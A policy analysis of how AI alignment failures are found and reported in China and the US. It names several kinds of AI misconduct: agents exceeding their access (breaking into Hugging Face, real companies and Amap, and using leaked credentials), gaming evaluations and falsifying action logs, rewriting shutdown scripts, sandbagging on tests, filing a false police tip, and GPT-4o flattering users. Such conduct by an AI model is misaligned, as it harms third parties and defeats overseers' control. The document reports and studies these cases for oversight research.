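Concordia runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which regularly tests leading Chinese and foreign models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its first report covered the year to late 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk index for loss of control rose by 50% in that year, more than in any other area. Risk indices stayed low for the GPT and Claude families, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and later fell in at least one area.

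Test results worsened during 2026. In May, Concordia reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had introduced a new version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise may reflect changes in how it measures risk. The stagnation reported in May is easier to interpret, and it probably matters more for alignment because it concerns control of the models themselves rather than misuse by people.

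The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models for the state. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds "frontier safety" to its older tests of content, resistance to attack and applications. The new part covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for agents and for industries such as energy, finance and transport. On paper, these additions cover much of what the 31 risks in the filing standard leave out.

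CAICT has published much less than the benchmark covers. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT's results are usually anonymous, and that in 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first 2026 results were for agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. A hospital choosing a model therefore cannot look up which one is most likely to fake a result, even if CAICT has measured it.

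CAICT still judges faults partly by content. It tested DeepSeek-R1 jointly with the company Ant Group and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A researcher looking for deception would instead check whether the plan stated in that reasoning matched what the model went on to do.

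### Tencent's agents and the zoo entrance

The first publicly known case of a major Chinese company acknowledging that its agents had acted outside their intended limits involved agents running on Tencent's cloud. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, they tried to collect information about parks and zoos, such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors use, from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. When Amap blocked their automated requests, the agents tried to get round the block by going through other websites and using access credentials that other people had accidentally made public.

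The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) reports 2,818 attempts, or about 256 a day. Most failed or returned blank pages, login screens or Amap's bot checks. Some returned information, including data on arrivals at Chengdu Zoo.

An outside group called Swarmchasers discovered the agents by accident. The group met at a hackathon where strangers from several countries were building tools to track runaway agents, according to *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. They noticed that Amap had suddenly become the most checked site on a public service that scans web pages for security threats. The agents had been using that service to reach Amap.

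The group published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still active, and then found a message suggesting that some of them had read it. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group added text that only software would notice, offering help with map data. Several agents wrote to ask for that help. One said that it was checking a public fact and that nothing sensitive was involved. It thanked the group when their answer matched its own, but refused to reveal details of its computer system. The group found no evidence that the agents were coordinating.

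Swarmchasers published its full report on 14 October, and Tencent responded two days later. The company said it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models, the browsing was unintended, and it had found no deliberate targeting. It also said the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models. It promised tighter network controls and better monitoring. Some agents identified themselves as Claude, but Eicher and colleagues think this was probably wrong. The case is therefore evidence about a Chinese operator's controls, but not necessarily about a Chinese model.

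The hackathon group, who were outsiders, could see the problem because the agents had left traces on a public website, and would have had nothing to notice if the agents had worked through a private service. Tencent was using the agents for evaluation and no customer was involved, so this is not an example of public use revealing a fault. It doesn't show the evaluation catching one either, since a marking system that checked only the final answer would have given full marks to an agent that used somebody else's credentials to find the right zoo entrance.

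The consequences were much milder than those of the American incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into outside systems. One possible explanation is that Chinese models are less capable. Officials at the CAC told a foreign diplomat in July that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models, and Eric Xu of Huawei has suggested that Chinese developers may need further advances before they encounter such cases. Another possible explanation is that similar incidents may have happened in China without becoming public, as Scott Singer told Reuters. The Tencent case gives this some support, because the company acknowledged it only after outsiders had published their evidence. But Chinese media could report the story the next day, so they were not banned from reporting on the subject.

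### Compliance or safety research?

According to AI Safety in China, CAICT wrote in November 2025 that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. The same report ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, though it recommended long-term monitoring. Singer says that American developers do noticeably more voluntary safety testing and that China started later. Chinese companies have also faced less pressure from whistleblowing employees, who might reveal what internal tests had found.

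This emphasis makes commercial sense because a company cannot open its chatbot to the public if it fails the content test, but faces no comparable penalty if it never tests for deception.

There were signs of change in the second half of 2026. In August, ByteDance reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by the former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its work as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and evaluating quality, which is narrower than its name suggests. That work might improve a model's behaviour, but it is not the same as checking whether an agent lies about what it has done. In October, ByteDance announced a unit focused on the safety of models and agents, which is a better sign. Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have also begun building internal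 teams to evaluate safety, according to people familiar with the companies.

A new team is weak evidence, because a company can create one and then ignore it. DeepSeek has provided stronger evidence by paying Concordia to test V4 Pro 0813 for manipulation, loss of control and several kinds of misuse. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Some were unflattering, such as the rewritten shutdown scripts and the model's tendency to look for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. China's filing standard does not require this kind of testing.

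Concordia published its findings on 26 November. If the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, hospitals and city offices could by then have been running their own copies, without DeepSeek's guardrails, for 15 weeks.

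## Do frontier-focused developers find serious failures earlier?

The most serious agent failures known by late 2026 happened while OpenAI, Anthropic and outside testers were measuring what models could do, but the developers often learned of them weeks or months later. Outsiders noticed the damage at Hugging Face and on a German wiki without knowing its cause. Ordinary users, by contrast, exposed ChatGPT's excessive flattery over a weekend.

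### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could pass without completing the task.

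This was an alignment failure, because agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Some also tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

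OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. Its technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another |
| About 26 May | Some agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team observes this and the notes |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test, but they advise that it need not stop |
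| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' role |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it announced the attack. According to Tom's Hardware, it had ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model two days after detecting it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

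About eight weeks after the internal team's observation, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The information was lost within the company even though OpenAI had skilled staff and working alarms.

A public release might not have exposed this behaviour sooner. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was running without the usual safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The July test created conditions that few customers would have encountered. But it was designed to measure hacking skill, and it had no reliable way to alert the company that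 agents had left the test.

### Spam on a German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site about programming, to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. Willison dates their first posts to 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed the posts nine days later and removed them as spam. In mid-June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

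The moderator was in the same position as a member of the public under a deployment-first strategy. They saw the fault quickly but had no particular reason to see it as an AI failure or to contact OpenAI, even though roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited it. The independent researchers who examined the wiki took this as a sign that OpenAI had found the agents and shut them down. If so, the company knew by about 22 June, when activity fell to zero, but the public did not learn of it until September. According to Reuters, the researchers had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters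 published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

More cases followed quickly once people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a German researcher who gave the wiki data to his own AI agent, told it to search for similar traces, and was sharing further sites within hours. Fortune (2026) soon put the number of additional websites at 12. As with Tencent's zoo agents, outsiders could find these cases because the agents had written on public pages.

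### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 runs, and by the next day they had identified three incidents. The earliest had happened in April. In all three, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

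In the first incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of production data. In the second, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Claude used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. In the third, it broke into a company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the attack.

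The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to nearly four months, and finding it took a day once somebody searched. Having staff or software read the transcripts as they arrived would probably have shortened that delay, and Anthropic concluded that real-time monitoring would have helped. More users or tests would not have shortened it.

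The first review missed a group of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation, which shows that a developer can find and publish a failure but still misclassify it. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Researchers reran the case of the malicious package from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to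 reckless pursuit of the task and biased reasoning about the evidence.

None of Anthropic's pre-release checks had revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the malicious package, because Claude's reasoning led it to classify the harm as simulated.

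An outside tester found a related problem using far fewer runs than Anthropic's July review. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). That is about 5,000 times the share in the July review. Neither figure is a general failure rate for Claude, because the exercises gave the models very different opportunities to do harm.

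### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

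CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The spam filter had probably prevented any harm to the murder inquiry, but it also made it unlikely that anyone would investigate where the tip came from.

This case is more relevant to a deployment-first strategy than the break-ins are. Haiku is Anthropic's range of small, cheap models, so Haiku 4.5 was a fairly modest system by mid-2026. Filling in web forms is also the sort of work a city office might give an agent. An office that sent thousands of forms a day might take even longer to notice a false one, unless it checked the agent's submissions.

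Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of overreach, some on US government websites. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effect on the outside world and were much less severe than the break-ins. Some occurred while Anthropic's staff were using Claude, which suggests that Claude can show a milder form of the same persistence in everyday work.

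### How users exposed GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. People soon posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business ideas and congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release a sycophantic update. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But none of the checks that decided a launch covered flattery, so OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

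User feedback helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. People can enjoy a flattering answer and press thumbs-up without considering whether it is good for them.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The flattering version was therefore fully available for around four days, whereas Anthropic's incidents went unread for months.

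Users noticed because the change was sudden and extreme. Anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare the two versions, and ridiculous replies made entertaining screenshots. Users would have had much less to compare if the model had always flattered people or had become slightly more flattering each month. Unlike the screenshots, the feedback from ChatGPT's rating buttons was favorable, so a government that relied on satisfaction scores to monitor its chatbots might have concluded that the update was an improvement.

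### Slower harms and real conversations

Restoring the old version removed the exaggerated flattery, but not necessarily ordinary flattery. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian allege that months of conversations with GPT-4o contributed to his suicide. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing the update could not have addressed the behaviour the family describes. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, but it acknowledged in an August 2025 statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

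State governments have since made broader claims against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, following Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping or failing to discourage people who were considering suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users.

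These are allegations, and a court may find that a particular death had other causes. A lawsuit can still reveal evidence that a complaint count cannot, because lawyers may obtain a user's full conversation history. But most suits begin after someone has been seriously harmed, so they are a poor way to find faults early. They also mix different kinds of failure. Encouraging a delusion may be an alignment failure, whereas dangerous medical advice could be a simple error.

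Researchers can look for slow harms directly in records of use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated, privacy-preserving methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them, or wrote complete personal messages that the user appeared to send unchanged. Severe risks occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

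The study measures the potential for harm, and the researchers could not find out what happened to most users afterwards. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement, so the people at risk may be among the least likely to complain.

Mass use provided evidence that laboratory tests had not, but Anthropic needed researchers to analyse it. Likewise, OpenAI's researchers had to count how often ChatGPT used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, because a user who received the right sum had no reason to report it.

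### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table lists the setting of each failure separately from who discovered it. A failure during a test does not count as discovered by the test if a moderator or victim noticed it first.

| Failure | Setting | Who discovered it | Delay | People or organisations harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the German wiki | OpenAI evaluations | A moderator, who took it for spam; OpenAI later | 9 days to the moderator; probably about 4 weeks to OpenAI; over 3 months to the public | The wiki and its moderator |
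| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI evaluation | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI identified the agents | 9 days from the start of the break-in; about 8 weeks from the first internal observation | Hugging Face and owners of misused accounts |
| Claude's first three disclosed break-ins | Anthropic evaluations | Anthropic, in a search of old records | Up to almost 4 months | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran the package |
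| Claude's January break-in | Anthropic evaluation | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | About 7 months | Third parties, number undisclosed |
| Claude's unsanctioned actions in the UK | Government evaluation | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Real people and organisations |
| False police tip | Automated web tasks at Anthropic | Anthropic | 81 days until police knew | No known harm |
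| GPT-4o's flattery | Public use | Users | About 2 days to recognition, 4 to removal | Uncounted; up to hundreds of millions exposed |
| Death alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* | Public use | The family | Over 4 months from the death to the lawsuit | One death, with the cause in dispute |

Averaging the delays for tests and public use would be misleading, because companies and journalists chose which cases to publish and the start of a slow harm is often impossible to date. The fault discovered fastest was also one that anybody could recognise on a screen, whereas the break-ins appeared in long computer records that hardly anyone was reading.

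The table undermines a simple argument for frontier-focused development, that failures during testing are caught early. An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a real company with customers, so the failure affected an outsider much as one in a public trial could.

### Would Chinese developers have found the same failures?

The American cases were severe partly because they involved more capable models than most Chinese offices use. OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown software weaknesses. A less capable model would probably have failed long before it reached Hugging Face.

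Capability is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's cases. Claude broke into the three organisations with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and many near-frontier models could probably do the same. Newer models also did not always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the malicious-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models' output correctly identified the environment as a simulation each time, so their better results may not carry over to the real internet.

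The kind of test also affects which failures developers find. All the break-ins occurred when a company had told agents to hack something and removed safeguards that customers would normally have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Chinese companies that run similar exercises could have similar failures, whatever their government's priorities, and companies that do not run them would have fewer to report.

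American firms have also disclosed more, though not always willingly. Four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and it published that finding the next day. It did not disclose the wiki incident until Reuters had the story. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Comparing the two countries by published incidents would therefore be misleading here too.

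One developer's disclosure can also lead others to discover incidents. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that the victims had missed. No comparable chain of disclosures is known among Chinese developers. If one of them publishes a serious case, its competitors may find several of their own.

The same American companies pursue both approaches. OpenAI restricts and tests some models while running one of the world's most widely used chatbots. It learned about flattery from the public and about coordination between agents from its own research, so it is difficult to credit either discovery to an American national strategy. Comparing the two cases within OpenAI removes some differences between countries, but the faults were very different. A fairer experiment would put the same model, with the same fault, into both a monitored trial and a wide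 release. Nobody has published such an experiment for a serious alignment failure, and deliberately exposing the public to one would be hard to justify.

### Models used only inside the company

A company can avoid exposing customers to a dangerous model by keeping it for its own staff. Madison Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 2026) that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

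Restricting access should reduce misuse, because fewer strangers can ask the model to help with an attack. It does less to prevent alignment failures, because internal agents may write software, run experiments and use powerful computers with fewer safeguards than a public chatbot has. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face attack supports that view.

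The public also cannot report a fault in a model it does not know exists. Only the company's staff and monitoring software, or outsiders who happen to notice traces of what an agent has done, can detect the fault. China has a similar gap because an assistant used only by a hospital's doctors is exempt from filing. The hospital's model is probably weaker, but an AI company usually has better records and more people who can interpret them. These advantages don't help much if nobody reads the records, or if staff who recognise a problem cannot get a test stopped.

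Employees can break that silence, as they did for the wiki and the Axios report. But an anonymous employee may know only part of what happened, and journalists generally cannot examine the model. Independent investigators can get more access, but the company largely controls the terms. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that any important removals are marked. The investigation did not cover events inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

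David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because they need continued access. METR acknowledged in its report that some of its drafting decisions were affected by awareness that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

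## Can known faults be reported, repaired and recalled?

China has binding deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents, and a guide to handling incidents in AI services. Both focus mainly on attacks, leaks and system failures, and the guide also on forbidden content. A model that misleads its users fits neither well. How quickly a known fault can be repaired depends largely on where the model runs. A developer can correct a model hosted on its own servers for all customers at once, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, because other people hold copies.

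### What the emergency guide covers

Suppose a resident finds that the city's assistant closed his complaint without anyone dealing with it, and he tells the city. The Chinese document that comes closest to covering what should happen next is an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which TC260 released on 22 September 2025. It is advice for companies that provide these services.

AI Safety in China describes three types of incident in the guide:

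- **Content incidents** involve harmful or illegal output, including advice on hacking or stealing data.
- **Data incidents** include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data.
- **Cyberattacks** include tampering with the model and flooding a service with requests until it fails.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories instead of three, probably because of an older standard. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) notes that TC260 took its classification method from the national standard for cybersecurity incidents, which has ten categories, including equipment failure and a catch-all for other incidents.

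The company grades an incident by the importance of the affected service and data, the loss to business and the harm to society. There are four levels. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be at level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at level 2. The company's work then has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** It sets up a response team, decides how staff should pass a problem upwards, and runs drills.
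2. **Monitoring and warning.** Software watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as the traffic to the service, and raises alerts.
3. **Response.** Staff classify the incident and contain it, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model. They notify regulators if it is significant.
4. **Review.** They audit what happened, share the lessons and update their plans and training.

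These steps are sensible, and most would help with any fault. But the closed complaints involve no illegal content, leak or attack, so they would probably fall into the catch-all category at the lowest level. The monitoring might miss them too, because the assistant's weekly report looks normal.

TC260 did not mention loss of control in the guide. There is no separate category for an agent that ignores an order to stop, and suspending the service may not stop an agent that has already copied itself to another computer. AI Safety in China suggests that the teams and reporting channels could later be used for such dangers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about China's whole emergency management system, which has had a settled structure since the early 2000s. The paper treats loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as the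 two ways AI could cause a disaster.

China is also taking its approach abroad. In August 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, received a revised Chinese draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services (ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026)).

### Who has to report, and how quickly

The binding duty to report incidents comes from the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China, including many organisations that never had to file an AI model, such as hospitals and city governments.

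| Who runs the network | Who receives the first report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | The department that oversees their sector, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies | Their own department's cybersecurity office | 2 hours |
| Everyone else | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours |

The operator must send a fuller account, with causes and lessons, within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Harm from software defects counts as an incident, even without an attacker. But the reporting duty applies only to the top three of four severity levels. A leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) would qualify. Several hundred wrongly closed complaints almost certainly would not, so the city would have no duty under these rules to report them.

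Even a report that meets the threshold mainly goes upward, from contractors to the operator, then to the authorities, and in serious cases to Beijing. The Measures don't require anyone to publish the reports or share them with other companies. If one city reported a serious fault in its assistant, another city using the same assistant might not hear about it.

In September 2026 Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies could send incident notices to organisations that use AI and to security firms, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). If a notice described the fault and named the affected model, the second city could look for the fault before any resident complained.

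California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both deadlines are much longer than China's, but California's law explicitly covers some cases of deception and loss of control. The state must also publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

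The short Chinese deadlines suit a power cut or a stolen database, where the damage is plain within hours. They suit an alignment failure less well, because the damage can take weeks to discover. OpenAI first saw agents misbehaving about eight weeks before it discovered that they had attacked another company. A report filed within four hours of that first sighting would have described only some odd messages.

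### Reasons to report and reasons to keep quiet

The CAC's Measures give operators a reason to report incidents honestly. An operator can get a lighter penalty, or none, if it had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan and reported on time. Penalties are heavier when an operator makes the harm worse by reporting late or hiding the incident.

That bargain is good, but it covers only incidents above the threshold. For smaller faults, the incentives are mostly commercial, and they conflict. The firm behind the complaints assistant might lose customers if it told all of them about the fault, but it could lose more if it said nothing and a newspaper found out. Many companies will risk staying silent when a fault is hard to see. Baidu had still not explained the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage five months later, although the stoppage was public knowledge, and OpenAI confirmed its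 agents' activity on the German wiki only after Reuters reported it.

In a city government, the official who would have to report the fault may be the one who bought the assistant. Reporting the fault would mean telling his superiors that the excellent figures they had seen for weeks were wrong.

Courts could change these calculations by making providers pay for the harm their systems do. In an early Chinese test, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he corrected it, it generated replies defending the information, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

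The court rejected the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, and that the company had never authorised this one. Under China's Civil Code, a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The court treated the chatbot as a service instead, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault for the false information. The court considered the company's care reasonable because it had displayed warnings about the limits of AI and used search results to make answers more reliable. Liang had also failed to prove a loss.

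In an opinion issued in 2026, the Supreme People's Court likewise took fault as the basis of liability.

Companies sometimes lose under fault-based liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about refunds. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the passenger could prove how much he had lost by relying on its answer when he bought his tickets.

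Liability under the rule should shorten the repair lag for faults that somebody has reported, because a company that receives a clear report and does nothing will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The rule does less to make companies look for faults. A provider might even prefer not to search its records, since whatever it found could later be evidence against it. A court could discourage this by treating a failure to monitor as carelessness in itself.

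Strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, would give providers a stronger reason to search for faults. But it might also lead them to withdraw useful services, because a chatbot can never be free of errors. The choice between strict liability and negligence may matter little to the resident whose complaint was closed. He has lost some time, the streetlight may not have been repaired, and the city or its supplier owns the logs he would need to prove negligence.

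### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260 took a much broader view of AI risk in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). The framework describes models that exceed their authority to finish a task, access outside resources without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse users' instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse on a test after recognising that it was a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

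These are alignment failures in the full sense, and TC260's own test for new public services still leaves them out.

On agents, the framework identifies four groups of risk:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | An agent has too much authority and uses a tool it shouldn't |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the user's intention or drifts from the task |
| Use of tools | A tampered tool feeds it false data |
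| Memory | It stores something wrongly, or an attacker plants a false memory |

The complaints assistant belongs mostly in the second group. An appendix gives a framework for managing agents' risks, and one of the five governing principles is to keep AI under human control, with monitoring, warnings and emergency response. TC260 also wants risks graded by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Grading by scale would mean that a system used in hundreds of cities deserves closer attention than the same system in one, which helps correct for targets that count only adoption.

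The framework identifies drawbacks in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders find it hard to check them and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and nobody can update or repair every copy.

The clearest change is the attention to agents and to examples of misbehaviour that has already happened. Version 2.0, a year earlier, had already responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, and TC260 had acknowledged loss of control before.

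The framework is "not mandatory" but is a benchmark that regulators may use, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It could still become the basis of a national standard, as TC260's 2024 technical document on testing chatbots did within two years. For now, a company could ignore the framework's passages on deception without breaking a rule.

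Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admitted that more familiar checks are also incomplete. Wang told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of models' safeguards.

### How a repair reaches users

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 offices use the same model, and a fault occurs once a day in each. If the developer hosts the model and takes 30 days to correct the fault, it occurs 30,000 times and then stops in every office.

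Now suppose each office runs its own copy of an open-weight model. The developer again needs 30 days, but it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Say 600 offices install it at once, 300 wait another 90 days and 100 never do. After a year, the fault has occurred about 90,500 times, three times as often as before. It is still occurring in 100 offices, and the developer probably doesn't know which ones.

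Some of those offices will have reasons for not updating. A hospital that has retrained the model on its own records would have to retrain the new version and test it again. Another office might have lost the contractor who installed the model. Each copy of an open-weight model has its own repair lag, and some copies are never repaired.

Central control also lets a bad update spread as fast as a good one, as happened with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o. An office with its own copy would have kept the old version until somebody chose to change it. It could also test that version once and know that the developer would not alter it overnight. This stability is an advantage if the office has competent staff, but otherwise it leaves old faults in place.

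The fault may also lie outside the model, as it did with the complaints assistant, and then correcting the model might not help. If the firm that built the assistant runs it for all its client cities, the firm needs only an afternoon to remove the assistant's ability to close complaints, whatever kind of model the assistant uses.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Developers of open models can control a release only until they publish the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

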